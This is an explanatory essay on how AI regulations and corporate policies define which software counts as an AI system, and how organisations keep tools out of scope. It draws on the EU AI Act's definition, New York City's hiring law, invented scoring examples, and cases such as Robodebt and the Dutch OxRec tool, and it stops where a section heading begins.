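# How oversight regimes decide what counts as an AI system, and how systems escape the definition

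## Why the definition comes first

Governments and companies oversee artificial intelligence mainly through rules that attach duties to a defined class of software. These oversight regimes include the European Union's AI Act, which is the best known, American state laws, guidance from bank supervisors and the internal policies of large firms. A regime's scope test is the wording that determines which systems it covers. In most cases, the organisation that owns a system applies the test itself. This saves effort because the owner usually knows the software best, but it also leaves the first decision to the party that would have to do the work of complying.

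The regimes have different requirements but apply them in roughly the same order. The scope test comes first. A system that meets it goes into a risk class and then into an inventory, a list of in-scope systems kept by an organisation or regulator (a published inventory is a register). The risk class determines the duties, such as testing the system before use or notifying the people it affects. Finally, someone outside the owner's team, perhaps an auditor or a legislative committee, checks whether the owner has followed the rules.

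Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, compare a yes-or-no scope test to a switch and a set of risk classes to a ladder, with heavier duties on each higher rung. They consider the switch easy to remember but too coarse to rely on alone. They think it works only if a "yes" leads to a first assessment, and a few systems then go on to closer scrutiny.

### One tool, two answers

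In an invented case, an analyst at a city welfare office builds a workbook to spot likely fraud in applications for rent support. The analyst reads through old fraud files, picks out recurring features and gives each a number of points: four for irregular income, three for a recent change of address, two for a missing document. The office refers any applicant with seven or more points to an investigator and withholds payment until the investigation ends. In its first year the workbook flags 800 people. Many of them are shift workers, whose income is irregular for reasons unrelated to fraud.

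Suppose the office decides that the workbook is in scope. Because the workbook affects access to public benefits, the office classes it as high-risk (the European Commission gives a system that decides on unemployment benefits as an example). The office writes an inventory entry that names the workbook's purpose, data and owner. It then has to test the workbook, and comparing the flagged applications with what the investigators found would reveal the problem with shift workers fairly quickly. Applicants learn that a score has delayed their payment, and they can object. A year later an auditor picks the entry from the inventory and asks to see the test.

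If the office decides that the workbook is just a spreadsheet, it gets no risk class, because risk classes rank only the systems in scope. The workbook still flags the same 800 people, but nobody writes an inventory entry for it, no test falls due and no applicant hears about the score. When the auditor asks for the inventory, every system on it is in good order, but the workbook isn't listed.

Other law still applies, including data protection rules and the right to appeal a refusal, which do not depend on whether software counts as AI. Most organisations also already have some way of overseeing their staff's decisions. The office has escaped the duties of one regime, but those are the duties written with scoring tools in mind.

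The Netherlands Court of Audit warned in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that Dutch government organisations assess the risk of their own systems and have an incentive to class them as minimal risk, because they then face fewer requirements. The incentive is presumably at least as strong when they decide whether a system counts as AI at all, since a system outside the definition is exempt from all the requirements.

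A wrong answer at the second step is also easier to find afterwards. Under the AI Act a provider may conclude that its system, although it belongs to a high-risk area, does too narrow a task to count as high-risk. The European Commission proposed to stop registering such systems, and the lawmakers refused, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The provider therefore still has to enter the system in the EU database, where a regulator can see the claim and dispute it. Software whose owner decided that it was never an AI system leaves no such entry. (The high-risk duties themselves have yet to start. Cooley gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.)

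### False exclusion and false inclusion

The office's second answer is a false exclusion because it leaves out a system that poses the risk the rule addresses. A false inclusion covers a system that does not pose that risk. Legal scholars call definitions that produce these errors under-inclusive and over-inclusive, and Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, judges both against the objective of the regulation. So if the legislature wrote a test that no spreadsheet can meet, the office applied the law correctly by leaving the workbook out, but its answer is still a false exclusion.

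The first complaints about a definition tend to be that it covers things it shouldn't. In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on the city's automated decision systems. At one hearing a city agency argued that the group's definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had retreated from examining how the city used such systems to defining which ones should be subject to oversight, as O'Shaughnessy (2022) recounts in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024) makes the same complaint about recent proposals for AI laws, some of which would cover ordinary work in mathematics, statistics and engineering.

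The argument for a broad definition is that simple methods do harm too. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, UK regulators used decades-old statistical methods to derive grades from teacher assessments and historical data. Students and parents protested, and senior civil servants eventually resigned. A definition aimed at modern machine learning would not have covered that algorithm. O'Shaughnessy concludes that regulators should start broad and narrow the scope only where enforcement requires it or where the harm is specific to complex systems. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal definitions, treat "this would cover a spreadsheet" as a stock objection and answer that spreadsheets are consequential technology when people make consequential decisions with them.

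Narrowing a test exchanges one error for the other, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agency has 200 software tools, 20 of which could wrongly cost somebody money. A broad test, "any computation that informs a decision", covers all 20, along with 130 harmless tools such as a formula for dividing the stationery budget. That makes 130 false inclusions and no false exclusions. The agency objects, and the legislature adds "and that uses machine learning". The test now covers 16 tools, 6 of them harmful, which makes 10 false inclusions and 14 false exclusions.

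Adding a condition with "and" can only remove systems from scope, so it cannot correct a false exclusion, while adding one with "or" can only bring more systems in. To reduce both false exclusions and false inclusions, the drafter has to replace the criterion with one that follows the risk more closely, and such criteria are hard to find. Schuett recommends combining several elements, as in a rule for facial recognition in law enforcement "based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples). This reduces false inclusions, but it would also exempt a police force whose facial recognition system learned in some other way. Schuett judges that definitions by technical approach, by application and by capability are all under-inclusive when used alone.

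The two errors also differ in who notices them. An agency that has to fill in forms for a formula that orders stationery knows it and can send someone to a hearing. A shift worker whose rent support is late may never learn that a score was involved. Most of the pressure on the wording is therefore likely to come from those who want a narrower definition.

### What the regimes define

Oversight regimes cover different kinds of software. The EU's law applies to AI systems, and its definition depends largely on whether the software infers how to produce its output. Other regimes cover automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps to make them, whether or not it uses machine learning. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a US bill that did not pass, had about the widest definition, covering any computation whose result "serves as a basis for a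 decision or judgment". *Department of Technology* (2023), the statute behind California's inventory, has a narrower one. It covers only processes that derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and that materially affect people, and it exempts calculators and databases.

Bank supervisors regulate models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI for now, on the ground that they are new and changing fast.

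The welfare workbook's status differs under each definition. In the EU, it probably isn't an AI system, because an analyst chose its fixed points by hand. Under the 2022 bill, it would clearly be an automated decision system. In California, the answer might depend on whether reading old files for patterns counts as data analytics. A bank that scored loan applicants with a similar spreadsheet could argue that the spreadsheet was simple arithmetic and keep it off the list of models.

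The definition of the regulated object seldom determines a regime's scope by itself. Adams and colleagues observe that who has which obligations often depends mainly on companion terms such as "deployer" or "consequential decision". The 2022 bill could use a very wide definition because it applied only to companies above a certain size and only to decisions in areas such as housing, credit and health care.

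Drafters have three main ways to define an AI system. They can go by technique, covering software because of how it works, for instance because it learned its rules from data. They can go by the system's role in a decision, regardless of how the software works. Or they can go by size, measured for example by the computing power used to train a model or the revenue of the company that runs it.

### Coverage

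Even a well-drawn test leaves the practical job of finding the systems that meet it. Coverage is the share of those systems that the inventory actually lists:

coverage = in-scope systems on the inventory ÷ all in-scope systems

Anyone with the inventory can work out the numerator of this fraction, but the denominator includes systems that nobody has reported. In the Netherlands, 70 government organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit about 433 AI systems they were using or had used, and only 5% of these appeared in the national Algorithm Register. The government introduced the register after a childcare benefit scandal in which, as DutchNews recalls in *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), algorithms had a central role in picking out suspected fraudsters and thousands of people were wrongly accused. Not every AI system has to go into the register, as DataGuidance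 notes in *Netherlands*, so the 433 include some that should not count towards its coverage. They also leave out systems that the organisations did not report, so true coverage could be higher or lower than 5%.

An outside audit may not show how many systems an inventory leaves out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed their AI inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Of the 20 agencies that reported uses of AI, 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two inventories contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO compared the inventories with the official instructions for compiling them, which works better for finding faulty entries than missing ones.

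A high coverage figure can also be misleading. If the invented agency lists 75 of the 150 tools that meet its broad test, coverage is 50%. If it adopts the machine-learning test and lists all 16 tools that meet it, coverage is 100%. But assuming the agency omits harmful tools at the same rate as the others, the first list contains ten of the twenty harmful tools, while the second contains six.

### Why banks are worth a look

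Organisations have kept AI inventories for only a few years, but banks have struggled for decades with a similar problem in end-user computing (EUC), meaning the spreadsheets, small databases and scripts that business staff build outside the IT department's controls. The welfare analyst's workbook is a typical example. Such tools cost next to nothing, their makers are rarely programmers, and there may be no purchase order or release log to show that one exists. Banks that wanted to control them had to ask staff what they had built and record the answers in an inventory. Organisations trying to list their AI are in much the same position. Mökander and colleagues report, from interviews with managers and software developers, that organisations often cannot produce an inventory of the AI systems they develop or use.

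Banks and many other organisations used these spreadsheets for important work. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires senior officers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting and an external auditor to evaluate that assessment. In *Sarbanes-Oxley*, Panko and Ordway (2008) examined what this meant for spreadsheets. In a poll during a 2005 webcast, with about 800 responses from finance professionals and company officers, 87.7% said that their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting. People who chose to attend such a webcast were not a random sample, but other surveys of the time also found spreadsheets in wide use. Few organisations had any policy on how staff should build or test them, even though auditors who examined working spreadsheets found errors in nearly all of them.

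Panko and Ordway describe a vicious circle in which a firm that does not test its spreadsheets never learns how often the spreadsheets are wrong, and so sees no need to test. The same happens when an owner places a system out of scope, because nobody then collects the evidence that would show the decision was a mistake.

They also describe a control that depended on the person it was supposed to watch. At Allfirst, a US subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, the currency trader John Rusnak hid losses that reached $691.2 million. The bank calculated a risk ratio for each trader, and back-office staff were meant to gather the figures independently. But Rusnak persuaded the staff to take the figures from his computer, where he had altered them.

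The comparison has some serious limits. A spreadsheet does not learn or act. A workbook like the welfare office's gives the same answer to the same figures until someone edits it, but the supplier of an AI service can change the underlying model overnight, and an AI agent can stop the payment itself. An inventory entry for an AI tool may therefore be out of date within weeks, while one for a workbook would stay accurate for years.

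The largest US banks also have government examiners on site who can ask to see a desk's files, while the authorities that oversee AI elsewhere mostly rely on what organisations send them. Banks have their own reason to look for bad models, which can lose them money, whereas the applicant bears the loss when the welfare office's workbook is wrong.

These last two differences make banks the easier case. Where banks failed to find their own spreadsheets, even with examiners on site and their own money at stake, a welfare office will probably do no better at finding its AI systems. Banks' successes are a less certain guide, since a method that worked in a bank may have worked because an examiner insisted on it.

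## Definitions based on how the software works

The EU's AI Act is the main example of a definition by technique. Article 3(1) defines an AI system in one sentence, which the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break into seven elements. The guidelines explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the law. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

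The welfare office's workbook, with its hand-picked points for irregular income and missing documents, shows how much work each element does.

| Element, in the Act's words | The Commission's reading | Does the workbook meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Runs on hardware and software of any kind | Yes |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Produces an output by itself, even if a person types in the data | Yes |
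| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Can learn while in use, but need not | Not required |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Works towards a goal that the developer stated or that its behaviour implies | Yes, it looks for fraud |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Its developers built it with AI techniques | Probably not |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Gives a result of one of these kinds | Yes, it recommends an investigation |
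| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Has an effect on its surroundings | Yes, a flag stops a payment |

Almost any program with a purpose and a result would meet every element of the definition except inference. Under the Commission's reading, the autonomy element excludes only systems that need full manual control. The Commission treats inference as indispensable, and the law firm Linklaters calls it "arguably the key element".

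The Commission ties the phrase "infers how to" to the period when developers build the system. It asks whether they used techniques by which a machine works out, from data or from encoded knowledge, how inputs should lead to outputs. A model that learned its weights last year and has not changed since therefore still counts. This sense of "infer" differs from the everyday one, in which a spreadsheet that adds up points and reports "likely fraud" has inferred something.

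The industry argument that regression-type insurance models are not AI systems has to rest on the Act's inference element alone. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) tests these models against the seven elements of the definition and finds that they fail on autonomy, adaptiveness and inference, largely because experts specify the equation and nothing in it changes during use. But the Act says only that a system "may" adapt, so a model that never adapts can still be an AI system. And a model that calculates a premium unattended seems autonomous enough on the Commission's reading.

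### From a list of techniques to "infers"

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it defined AI as software developed with a technique listed in an annex. The annex had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, along with search and optimisation methods. This list settled many awkward cases, but it also covered a great deal of ordinary software, because any statistical method that produced a prediction counted as AI.

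The Council, where the member states' governments sit, dropped the statistical group of techniques in December 2022 and added the idea that a system infers how to reach its objectives. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, leaving techniques out of the definition and borrowing from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose definition several governments already used. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition so that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU's negotiators adopted that wording in their agreement the following month. They also made autonomy and adaptiveness part of the test for what counts as an AI system, whereas the OECD mentions them only in a second sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ from one another.

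Part of the list survives in Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, but it omits the old statistical group. A statistical method now counts only if it is also machine learning, and some methods could be classed either way. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event from several variables, has been a standard statistical tool since the middle of the twentieth century, and it also appears in the opening chapters of most machine-learning textbooks.

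Whether traditional techniques count as AI matters a great deal to banks. Lenders build credit scores mostly with such techniques, including logistic regression and decision trees, according to the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024). *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission had told member states it considered regression techniques to be AI. Two months later, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a disagreement between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The guidelines came out the next day and listed logistic regression among the exclusions.

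Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial lobbies helped move the Commission towards the narrower reading. The Institute of International Finance, a trade body for large financial firms, also asked for supervised machine learning to be excluded, but did not succeed (IIF, 2024). That exclusion would have removed most fraud detectors and spam filters, which the Commission uses as standard examples of AI.

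### What the Commission leaves out, and why

The guidelines exclude four kinds of software from the definition. The least disputed is basic data processing, meaning programs that follow explicit human instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples include a database filter that lists last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard of sales by region.

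Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks some moves ahead and rates each position with a formula. The program falls outside the definition because its programmers wrote the formula and the program did not learn from past games.

Simple prediction systems use little data, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. The Commission accepts that such systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes them from the definition of an AI system because a basic statistical rule could perform as well.

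The exclusion for mathematical optimisation has caused most of the trouble. The Commission's examples are machine-learning components that speed up a calculation whose method was already settled, for instance by approximating the physics of clouds inside a weather model. Such a component makes the computation faster without changing how the larger system reaches decisions, which is a sensible reason to exclude it. But the same passage also excludes "linear or logistic regression methods", for a different reason. The Commission writes that these methods can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that long-established use may be a sign of this.

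It is hard to find one principle that explains all four exclusions. The law blog Data Protection Report concluded that the examples "appear to lack an obvious underlying logic" and traced part of the problem to Recital 12. The recital excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons" but includes knowledge-based approaches, in which people also write the rules. So the guidelines count an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which applies rules supplied by doctors, as AI, but not the chess program. Both kinds of program chain rules together and reach conclusions that none of their authors wrote down, so that ability doesn't justify treating them differently.

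*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), disputes the guidelines' reasons for excluding some systems. Under Recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough. It also objects that a method's age has no bearing on whether it infers, and that performance is an equally odd ground for exclusion. ICCL reads the disputed passage as covering regression only where it speeds up some other calculation. On that reading, a regression that helps decide who gets public assistance would remain an AI system.

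German banks and insurers read the same passage as excluding stand-alone regression from the Act altogether. The text supports either reading. Describing regression as an optimisation method does not resolve the ambiguity, because computers fit both logistic regressions and neural networks by optimisation.

### The case for leaving simple software out

The exclusion can be justified even though its examples are poor. Recital 12 requires some line between AI and simpler traditional software, and without one the Act would apply to most of the programs in any office. Data Protection Report suggests that the exclusion may also exist because the Act is meant for new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand.

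Financial firms add their own arguments. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a joint paper with the insurers, stresses that anyone can see how each variable affects a regression's result and can reproduce that result. Banks already validate these models under other rules, so the Act would add a second layer of paperwork. The Association of German Banks concedes that regressions have a very limited capacity to learn, but sees none of the Act's targeted risks in them. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the European Central Bank's opinion of March 2026 similarly holds that regression used in credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk, because it is transparent and well established.

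Perhaps the best argument comes from the actuaries, who argue that a firm has less reason to choose a transparent model over an opaque one if both carry the same duties.

Meeting the definition does not by itself place many demands on a system's owner. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the duties attach to particular uses. A sales forecast built with regression could count as an AI system with little effect on its owner. Excluding simple software from the definition matters mainly when that software does one of the listed high-risk jobs, such as scoring borrowers, and there transparency is only a partial answer.

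*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compares several kinds of model on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. The logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, but its disparate-impact ratio was 0.67, meaning applicants from a marginalised group got a favourable result about two-thirds as often as others. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A neural network was more accurate but had a worse ratio, 0.58.

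The industry can fairly cite the gap between those two figures. But the regression was already well below the warning line, and a reader of its equation could not have seen that without comparing the outcomes for the two groups. Alcarva also found that corrections could raise the ratio to about 0.85 with a small loss of accuracy. A lender would attempt such corrections only after measuring the problem.

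### One loan, four tools

Suppose someone applies for a consumer loan at four banks, each of which uses a different tool to decide. The applicant has been in the same job for three years, spends 25% of income on existing debts and has missed one payment. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains, in its account of the Commission's latest draft guidance, that an AI system that scores people for consumer loans is high-risk. Each bank's tool is therefore high-risk if it meets the definition of an AI system.

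At the first bank, an experienced credit officer has written a points table. An applicant gets 30 points for at least two years in a job and 40 for debt payments below 30% of income, and loses 25 for each missed payment. The bank lends at 40 points or more. This applicant meets both conditions but has missed one payment, so the score is 30 + 40 − 25 = 45 and the bank approves the loan. A person chose every number, so the table is very probably outside the definition. Some doubt remains because the table encodes an expert's knowledge, as expert systems do, and the guidelines name expert systems as an AI technique. Practitioners disagree even about expert systems, and the German Banking Industry Committee lists rule-based ones in health insurance as outside the definition.

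Another bank uses logistic regression. It gives a computer 10,000 old loans, marked as repaid or not, and the computer finds the weights that fit them best. Say the result is:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.9 × missed payments + 3.0 × debt share − 0.15 × years in job

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. For this applicant they are −3.0 + 0.9 + 0.75 − 0.45 = −1.8, which makes p about 14%. The bank lends when p is below 15%, so the applicant gets the loan here as well.

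The bank's model learned from labelled examples, which the Commission describes as supervised learning, a form of machine learning. But the Commission's guidelines also list logistic regression among their exclusions. The bank can cite the guidelines for now, but a court could easily disagree with them. Its position is weaker if it keeps retraining the model or feeds it variables that another model generates. Even the German banks accept that in those cases a regression can be part of an adaptive system.

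Lenders often convert a regression into points so that staff can use it easily. If the bank multiplies the weights by 20, a missed payment adds 18 points, each ten percentage points of debt share adds 6, and each year in the job subtracts 3. The applicant scores 18 + 15 − 9 = 24, and the bank lends to anyone who scores under 25.

In a spreadsheet, this table looks just like the credit officer's. Both are a few fixed numbers that add up to a score, and both could treat the same people unfairly. An inspector who opened the two files could not tell which table came from a computer, although that may decide which one is an AI system. The source of the numbers may also decide whether the welfare workbook is an AI system. If the analyst had let the spreadsheet's regression function choose the points, the argument that a person wrote the rules would no longer apply.

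The third bank uses boosted trees. A computer builds a short decision tree, builds another to correct the first one's errors, and continues for several hundred trees. This is machine learning and almost certainly in scope. If the trees performed no better than the regression, the bank might try to claim the exclusion for systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. But the Commission's examples for that exclusion are plain averages, so the argument would probably fail.

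At the fourth bank, a loan officer pastes the application into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether to lend. The guidelines cite language models as an example of machine learning, so the chatbot is clearly an AI system. The bank may also have taken on the provider's duties by using the chatbot this way, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

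| Tool | Who or what set the rule | AI system under the Act? | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's points table | A credit officer | No | Fairly sure |
| Logistic regression | A computer, from old loans | No under the banks' reading of the guidelines, yes under ICCL's | Unsettled |
| Boosted trees | A computer, from old loans | Yes | Nearly certain |
| Language model | A computer, from vast amounts of text | Yes | Certain |

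Whether an old scorecard counts as an AI system may not matter in practice for years, because the high-risk duties apply to systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them.

Most credit scoring today falls in the table's uncertain row. Data Protection Report therefore advises firms to ask first whether a tool does one of the high-risk jobs, and to turn to the definition only if it does. For practices that the Act bans, where fines reach 7% of worldwide turnover, its lawyers would not rely on the definition at all.

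### No revision so far

When the Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, it promised to update them as necessary. The version it formally adopted on 29 July 2025 did not change the sentences about regression and simple prediction that ICCL had criticised. The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since.

In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee was concerned that it saw signs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, was reconsidering its position and might extend the definition to common statistical methods. A month later the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) simply referred readers to the 2025 text for the meaning of "AI system".

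The Commission's proposal to simplify the Act also left the definition unchanged, and the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL complained that the definition remained a major source of uncertainty. In June 2026, DLA Piper said that deciding which existing systems are AI, and where one system ends and the next begins, were still among the harder tasks for financial firms.

### Simple software that did harm

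Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-known case of harm caused by simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. People received a debt notice unless they could show that this was wrong, which often required payslips several years old.

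A simplified example shows the error. Someone earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, loses the job and claims benefits for the other sixteen, correctly reporting no income. Their income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$175 in each of the sixteen fortnights and demands A$2,800 that the person does not owe.

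In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. The software would not have counted as an AI system under the EU definition, because officials wrote the rule and the software applied it by dividing, comparing and subtracting. The European Commission uses averages as its standard example of software too simple to count as AI.

One argument for the narrow definition is that Australia did not need an AI law to make the scheme illegal. Social security law already did, and claimants eventually won in court. A wider definition might not have prevented the scheme either, because officials had already been warned. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised against income averaging before the launch. Still, a duty to test the software on known cases and publish the results would have exposed the error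 to people outside the department much sooner than the courts did.

The Dutch probation service used a formula called OxRec to estimate whether suspects and convicted people would reoffend, and judges drew on the resulting reports for sentencing and early release. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors found that the service had swapped two formulas in 2018, applying the one for convicted people to suspects and vice versa. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the tool also failed to take proper account of drug use, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

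The service assessed risk in about 44,000 cases a year, and the swap went uncorrected for about seven years. In most cases the errors made the risk look lower than it was. The service has stopped using the tool. Its director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or served longer sentences as a result, but thought it very unlikely.

OxRec's status under the definition is uncertain, like that of the bank's regression. Its developers fitted it to the Swedish data with a Cox model, a relative of logistic regression that estimates the time until an event occurs. The German actuaries list Cox models among the classical methods they want excluded from the definition. They argue that such models are reproducible and that experts can trace every result, which is true of OxRec. But a reproducible model with a misplaced formula gives the same wrong answer each time, and traceability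 helps only if someone checks the results. Researchers who examined the tool in 2020 warned that its use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling, but the swap remained.

It is unclear whether the service had entered OxRec in the national Algorithm Register. Registration was still voluntary at the start of 2026, according to *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions by public authorities. An entry might not have revealed the swap, since a description of a tool can be accurate while its formula is wrong. The inspectors found the fault because they were examining the software itself, as part of a wider study of the government's algorithms. Dutch official guidelines define an algorithm broadly enough to include any formula that a computer runs to make a prediction, so nobody had to establish first whether OxRec was AI.

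## Definitions based on the system's part in a decision

Drafters can avoid the argument over whether regression counts as AI by basing the definition on how much a decision depends on the software's output, rather than on how the software works. A person usually signs off on the decision, so the drafter has to specify how much the software must influence it. The wording in use ranges from very broad to quite narrow.

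The statute behind California's inventory covers software that state agencies use to "assist or replace" human discretion. New York City's law on hiring software covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. In 2024, US federal agencies had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. Since April 2025, the federal test has been whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision.

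Suppose an employer ranks job applicants by a total score. Software that reads their résumés supplies 30% of the total, an interview 45% and a written test 25%. The table applies each wording to the résumé software, leaving aside which organisations each regime covers.

| Wording | Where it comes from | Does the résumé software meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "assist or replace" | California's inventory of state systems | Yes |
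| "control or significantly influence" | US federal agencies, 2024 | Very probably |
| "substantially assist or replace" | New York City, hiring and promotion | No, because the interview counts for more |
| "a principal basis" | US federal agencies, since 2025 | Probably not, though "a" leaves room for more than one |

"Substantially assist" is lower in the table than "significantly influence" because the city's regulators gave it a narrow meaning, though it sounds no narrower in ordinary English. The order of the last two rows is also debatable, since the federal government has no formula for "principal" like New York's for "substantially".

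### How a human reviewer changes the answer

In the welfare office, a score of seven points on the workbook stops an applicant's payment before anyone has looked at the case. Judged by its role alone, the workbook would meet all four wordings. Suppose the office asks a clerk to check each flagged application first. The clerk sees the score and the file, has about three minutes, and confirms 780 of the 800 flags. The office can then say that the clerk decides and the workbook merely informs the decision. The workbook still assists the decision, but whether it is still a principal basis depends on how much the clerk relied on the score.

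The rate of agreement doesn't show whether clerks rely on the workbook. A clerk who confirms 97.5% of the flags may be copying the workbook, or may have read every file and found that the workbook was usually right. An owner could learn more by giving the same 200 files to two groups of clerks, showing the score to only one group, and counting how many more payments that group stops. Neither New York's rule nor the federal memo requires an experiment like this before an owner decides that a tool isn't covered.

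The office could also argue that the real decision is the investigator's finding of fraud months later, in which the workbook plays no part, even though the applicant's rent was late because of the earlier step.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, cover technology that a business uses to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. This means deciding without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision. The final version's test is narrower than any in the table, because a qualified reviewer takes the software out of scope even if the score largely determines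 the decision. But an inspector can check some of the conditions, for instance by asking what training the reviewers had and how long they spent on each file, and the clerk with three minutes might well fail to meet them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law is the best-studied example of a test based on the software's role. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it gives them an above-median score. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

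New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines the tools it covers by both their technique and their role in a decision. It covers software "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. It exempts tools that neither support such decisions nor materially affect people, and gives calculators, spreadsheets and databases as examples. A spreadsheet that ranks applicants is therefore not obviously exempt.

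The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then had to explain what "substantially" meant. Under its final rule, an employer's use of a tool's output meets the test in any of three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

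The department said it revised the definition in December 2022 "to ensure greater focus". DCWP's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022) already included the requirement to rely "solely on a simplified output", with no other factors. Between that draft and the final rule, the department widened the other half of the definition, which concerns technique. It now covers methods in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their relative importance. A regression would qualify, but a points table whose weights a manager set by hand would not, even if the manager chose them in order to discriminate.

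The rule on weights can treat two nearly identical uses of the same tool differently. Suppose an employer requires a total of 65 points, and an applicant gets 40 from the software, 80 in the interview and 70 in the test. If the weights are 40%, 35% and 25%, the total is 16 + 28 + 17.5 = 61.5, and the applicant fails. The software has the largest weight, so the tool is in scope. If the employer swaps the weights of the software and the interview, the total is 14 + 32 + 17.5 = 63.5. The applicant still fails, but the tool is now out of scope. Under either set of weights, the applicant would have passed with a software score of 60.

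Official weights can also be a poor guide to what determines the result. In the employer's original scheme, the interview counted for 45% and the software for 30%. If interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 75 points, the interview can change an applicant's total by little more than 2 points. If the software's scores range from 10 to 95, the software can change the total by about 25. The software then largely determines the ranking, yet the employer can truthfully say that the interview has the greatest weight. Many recruiters use no explicit weights, so the weight attributed to the software depends on how the employer describes the recruiters' judgement.

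Under New York City's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (DCWP, 2023), a tool used to screen candidates at any stage can be in scope, even if people make the final choice. But the guidance excludes software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates for a specific job. People the software never invites therefore have no right to a notice.

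### Who decided that the law applied to them

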